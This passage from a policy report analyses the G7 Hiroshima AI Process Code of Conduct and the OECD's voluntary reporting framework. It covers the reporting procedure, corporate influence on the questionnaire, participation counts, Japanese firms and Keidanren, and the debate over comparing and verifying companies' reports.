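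Habuka and Socol de la Osa otherwise favour the Code, but their main complaint is that it is vague. They write that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". For example, one developer might give outside testers three months with an unreleased model, and another might give them two days. Both could say that they had taken "appropriate measures", and the Code gives no basis for deciding which was right. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest a glossary, a list of typical risks, risk categories, and standard formats for transparency and incident reports.

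A defender of the Code could argue that more detail would have delayed agreement and soon gone out of date, and that technical standards can supply it later. This is reasonable for matters such as how to run a test, but less convincing for how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question that engineers cannot settle in a standard.

The other complaint is that developers face no consequences for ignoring the Code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that soft law can still have legal and commercial effects. Companies may follow it to prepare for later regulation, customers can refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry warn that companies may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate. In December 2025 the G7 ministers argued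 that the Code's reporting framework strengthens accountability through voluntary action.

These pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation and have demanding customers. They do little for a job applicant rejected by a faulty system, since the applicant has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model was involved. A reckless developer can also decline to take part. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose certification for high-risk systems, repeated audits and cheap ways to settle disputes, and suggest that governments discuss shifting the burden of proof away from people who claim harm. That shift would normally require a change in the law, so the system would no longer be purely voluntary.

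Keidanren accepts regulation where AI affects human life, and this test also gives some support to binding rules, because the first risk on the G7's list is that AI will make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. Keidanren was writing about uses of AI, so it could answer that the law should punish harmful uses and leave developers to voluntary rules. But some dangers in the Code, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model that copies itself, can arise before anyone uses the model.

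## Public reporting: what companies disclose and who takes part

A voluntary code depends a good deal on reputation, so outsiders need a way to find out what companies do to follow it. The G7 provides this through its reporting framework, a questionnaire run by the OECD.

### How reporting works

The rules are in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and an organisation goes through roughly these steps:

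1. It checks that it is eligible. Its home country must belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI.
2. It answers every question, leaving out anything confidential.
3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD confirms that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work.
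5. The OECD publishes the report in full. If the organisation has also committed to the Code, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process).
6. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

Despite the Code's focus on developers, companies that only deploy AI can report too, and a Korean preparatory school has done so twice. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven parts, each tied to some of the Code's 11 actions:

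| Part | Actions in the Code | One thing it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Use of independent experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Publication of red-teaming results |
| 4. Governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Staff training on risk policies |
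| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | Work on bias, security and robustness |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | Projects that support the Sustainable Development Goals |

A report is the organisation's own account of itself. The OECD checks that answers are present and links work, but it does not compare the account with records or tests, or certify that the organisation met a standard. It says that a listing is not an endorsement. For example, if a company writes that outside experts test every model before release, the OECD does not confirm this with the experts.

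The OECD may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But since the OECD does not check the substance of reports, someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the problem first.

### How companies shaped the questionnaire

In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to help with the monitoring they had promised. A task force of 17 organisations helped design it. The members, all listed in Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. NTT and NEC were the two Japanese members.

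The OECD then tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The next steps were to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, to avoid duplication, and to build an online form. The framework opened in February 2025.

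This is the clearest case of business influence on the Hiroshima AI Process, because some of the companies that would answer the questionnaire helped write it. But the influence came from individual companies. The task force included no business federation, so NTT's role in it cannot be credited to Keidanren.

Companies also contributed to version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The first version relied almost entirely on written answers, while the second adds multiple-choice questions. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and lets an organisation identify itself as a model developer, application developer or deployer. One aim was to make reporting easier for small firms, which may have no dedicated AI policy staff.

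Microsoft had proposed separate modules for those three roles six months earlier. Its proposal appears in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a guide for companies by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025). The three researchers asked for something similar, so the change is better evidence of influence by participants in general than by one company.

### How many organisations have reported

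Published counts of 19, 20, 24 and 25 are all correct for different dates in 2025. The totals below come from the publication dates on the OECD's list as it stood on 30 November 2026:

| Date | Total reports | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | First round |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |
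| 2 October 2026 | 56 | 31 reports under version 2.0 |
| 19 November 2026 | 60 | Four more under version 2.0 |

The 60 reports come from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and produced ten of the 35 reports under version 2.0 but none of the 2025 reports. Encouragement from a host government may therefore have a large effect on participation.

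Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had promised to use version 2.0 when it came out. The OECD (2026) published their names, and fewer than half of them had a new report on its list by the end of November. Some of the others may still be preparing one, because the next OECD analysis will include reports submitted up to 15 January 2027.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported in both years. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported, although Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force and Mistral AI was among those that pledged in May 2026. Amazon reported in 2025 but not yet under version 2.0. No Chinese developers are on the list, and they probably could not join, since China is outside the groups of countries that qualify.

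More governments have backed the Process than companies have reported under it. The Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Organisations in 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, may be unable to report because their governments have not joined the right OECD bodies or agreements.

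The Friends Group also has a Partners' Community of 27 companies and international organisations that help governments put the Process into practice. Most of the AI developers and deployers in it have reported. SoftBank joined in the 2024 financial year, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that ten more organisations joined in October 2025, including CAIDP itself, a civil society group. The Friends Group adopted an action plan at a meeting in Tokyo in March 2026.

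### The Japanese companies and Keidanren

Seven Japanese companies announced on the day of the launch that they would take part, as listed in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025). All seven reported within three months:

| Company | First report | Report under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
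| NTT | 11 April 2025 | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | No |
| NEC | 15 April 2025 | Yes |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | No |
| KDDI | 18 April 2025 | Yes |
| Fujitsu | 22 April 2025 | Yes |
| Rakuten | 23 April 2025 | Yes |

Hitachi and ABEJA followed in November 2025, giving Japan nine of the 25 reports that year, more than any other country. SoftBank and Preferred Networks also pledged to use version 2.0. Their first reports were still on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026, when they were more than 19 months old, so the OECD does not seem to apply the 12-month rule very strictly.

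Companies did not need to belong to Keidanren to take part. Rakuten left the federation in 2011, and its founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, heads a rival one, the Japan Association of New Economy. Rakuten nevertheless pledged on the same day as the other companies, reported in the same month and reported again in 2026. Keidanren, whose officers include the heads of NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi, may have encouraged some of its members. But the Japanese government is a likelier common cause of the turnout, since it had promoted the Process from the start and announced the pledges itself.

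### The same question, two answers

The first question in the 2025 questionnaire is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". NTT (2025) answered that it uses a common checklist and a policy for the whole group, with three levels of risk: unacceptable, high and limited. It prohibits anything at the unacceptable level.

In this disclosure, NTT says that it has one system for all its companies and that it rules some uses out, but not which uses belong in which level, who decides, or whether it has ever turned down a project as a result.

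Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about how the company classifies risks only by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its online Transparency Hub. It answers most of the other questions in the same way.

That does not mean NTT manages risk better. Anthropic also refers readers to its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document about one model, and a reader who follows the links may well find more detail than NTT provides. But a company can change its website after the OECD publishes the report, so someone studying Anthropic's policy as of April 2025 would need to know what the page contained then.

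The two companies also do different work. NTT's system sorts uses of AI across a large telecommunications group, while Anthropic develops models that others will use in ways it cannot fully foresee. KDDI (2025) is easier to compare with NTT because it is also a telecommunications company and sorts risks by use case, based on its published AI principles. Even so, a customer could not tell from their answers whether NTT and KDDI would treat the same product the same way.

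### What the reports show together

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses the first 20 reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. The 20 organisations volunteered to take part and described their own practices. Companies with little to show had no reason to participate, so the findings probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

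Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and were more critical. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and many did not distinguish current practices from plans. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practice, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. The shortest report was nine pages, and Microsoft's was 60.

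Some of this was due to the questionnaire's wording. For example, a company asked whether it has a privacy policy can answer yes without elaborating. Bogen and colleagues also found that developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail in their reports than they could have, and referred readers to their own documents instead. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's ten authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties, if they had any effect, would probably have softened the criticism.

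### What companies gain and what it costs them

Ema and colleagues interviewed staff who had worked on the reports of 11 of the first 19 participants, seven of them Japanese and four American. The companies had written for different readers, including international bodies, regulators, business customers and the general public. Many also valued the reporting process internally because it meant bringing legal, technical and commercial staff together and finding out what each department was doing. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also mentions coordination and staff capacity among the benefits participants reported.

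According to the handbook, Preferred Networks, which builds language models, found that its sales teams could use the report to explain its AI governance to clients. SoftBank said the work had led to better ethics training and clearer internal rules for generative AI. Employees of the companies wrote these accounts, and the handbook is meant to attract new participants, so the accounts probably leave out disappointments.

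The main burden is staff time, and the amount varied a lot between companies. Some mostly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the reporting to other departments and coordinate with them. Interviewees also complained that questions overlapped and that it was unclear whether to describe one model or the whole company.

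KDDI had an AI model write its first draft from public sources in seconds, and staff then checked the answers. This is a sensible way to save time and avoid leaking secrets. But it suggests that a company can produce much of a report without learning anything new about itself, in which case the internal benefits would be smaller.

Organised business supported the framework before any of this evidence was available. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* is dated 14 April 2025, shortly before the OECD announced the first reports. It calls the framework "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance, but says participation should be voluntary and stresses that the framework is for developers of the most advanced systems. It also asks for regulatory interoperability and consistent expectations about transparency.

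Version 2.0 is open to a much wider group than Business at OECD described in its statement. Keidanren is linked to Business at OECD, but the statement does not mention Keidanren and is not evidence that Keidanren took a separate position.

### Can anyone compare or check the reports?

Business at OECD welcomed the prospect of comparing companies' measures, but companies seem to want only certain kinds of comparison. In June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to a meeting of participants, officials and academics, and some of them objected strongly.

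The researchers came to share much of this concern. They argue that rankings would discourage companies from taking part, and that those that stayed would work on their scores instead of their practices. They would rather give companies credit for openness when they report, and leave audits to other schemes.

This is a good argument against league tables but a weaker one against verification. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. A company could do that without being ranked against anyone. An audit would cost money, though, and a small firm might reasonably decide not to report at all if readers came to expect one.

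Version 2.0 does more to make reports comparable than to verify them. Some answers are now multiple choice, which makes them easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, for example, finds that 26 of the 31 organisations in its sample build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. A regulator could use these counts to see where the gaps are likely to be.

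The numbers still depend on what companies choose to report. A developer that held an afternoon's discussion could tick the same box as one that spent three months testing. The written answers may show the difference if they are detailed enough.

It has also become easier to follow one company over time. In 2025 the handbook criticized the practice of replacing a company's old report with its new one, because readers could not see what had changed. The OECD's list now has separate entries for 2025 and 2026, so readers can compare a company's two reports, although some answers are hard to match because the questionnaire changed.

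For now, business customers probably have the best chance of checking a report, because they have leverage over suppliers that members of the public lack. A bank choosing an AI supplier could start with the supplier's report, ask for evidence behind the most important answers, and write some of those answers into the contract. The handbook similarly recommends treating the report as a first step before more detailed checks.

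Bogen and colleagues would like governments in the Friends Group to count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part than reputation alone. It would also make exaggerating in a report more profitable, so governments would need to do some checking themselves.
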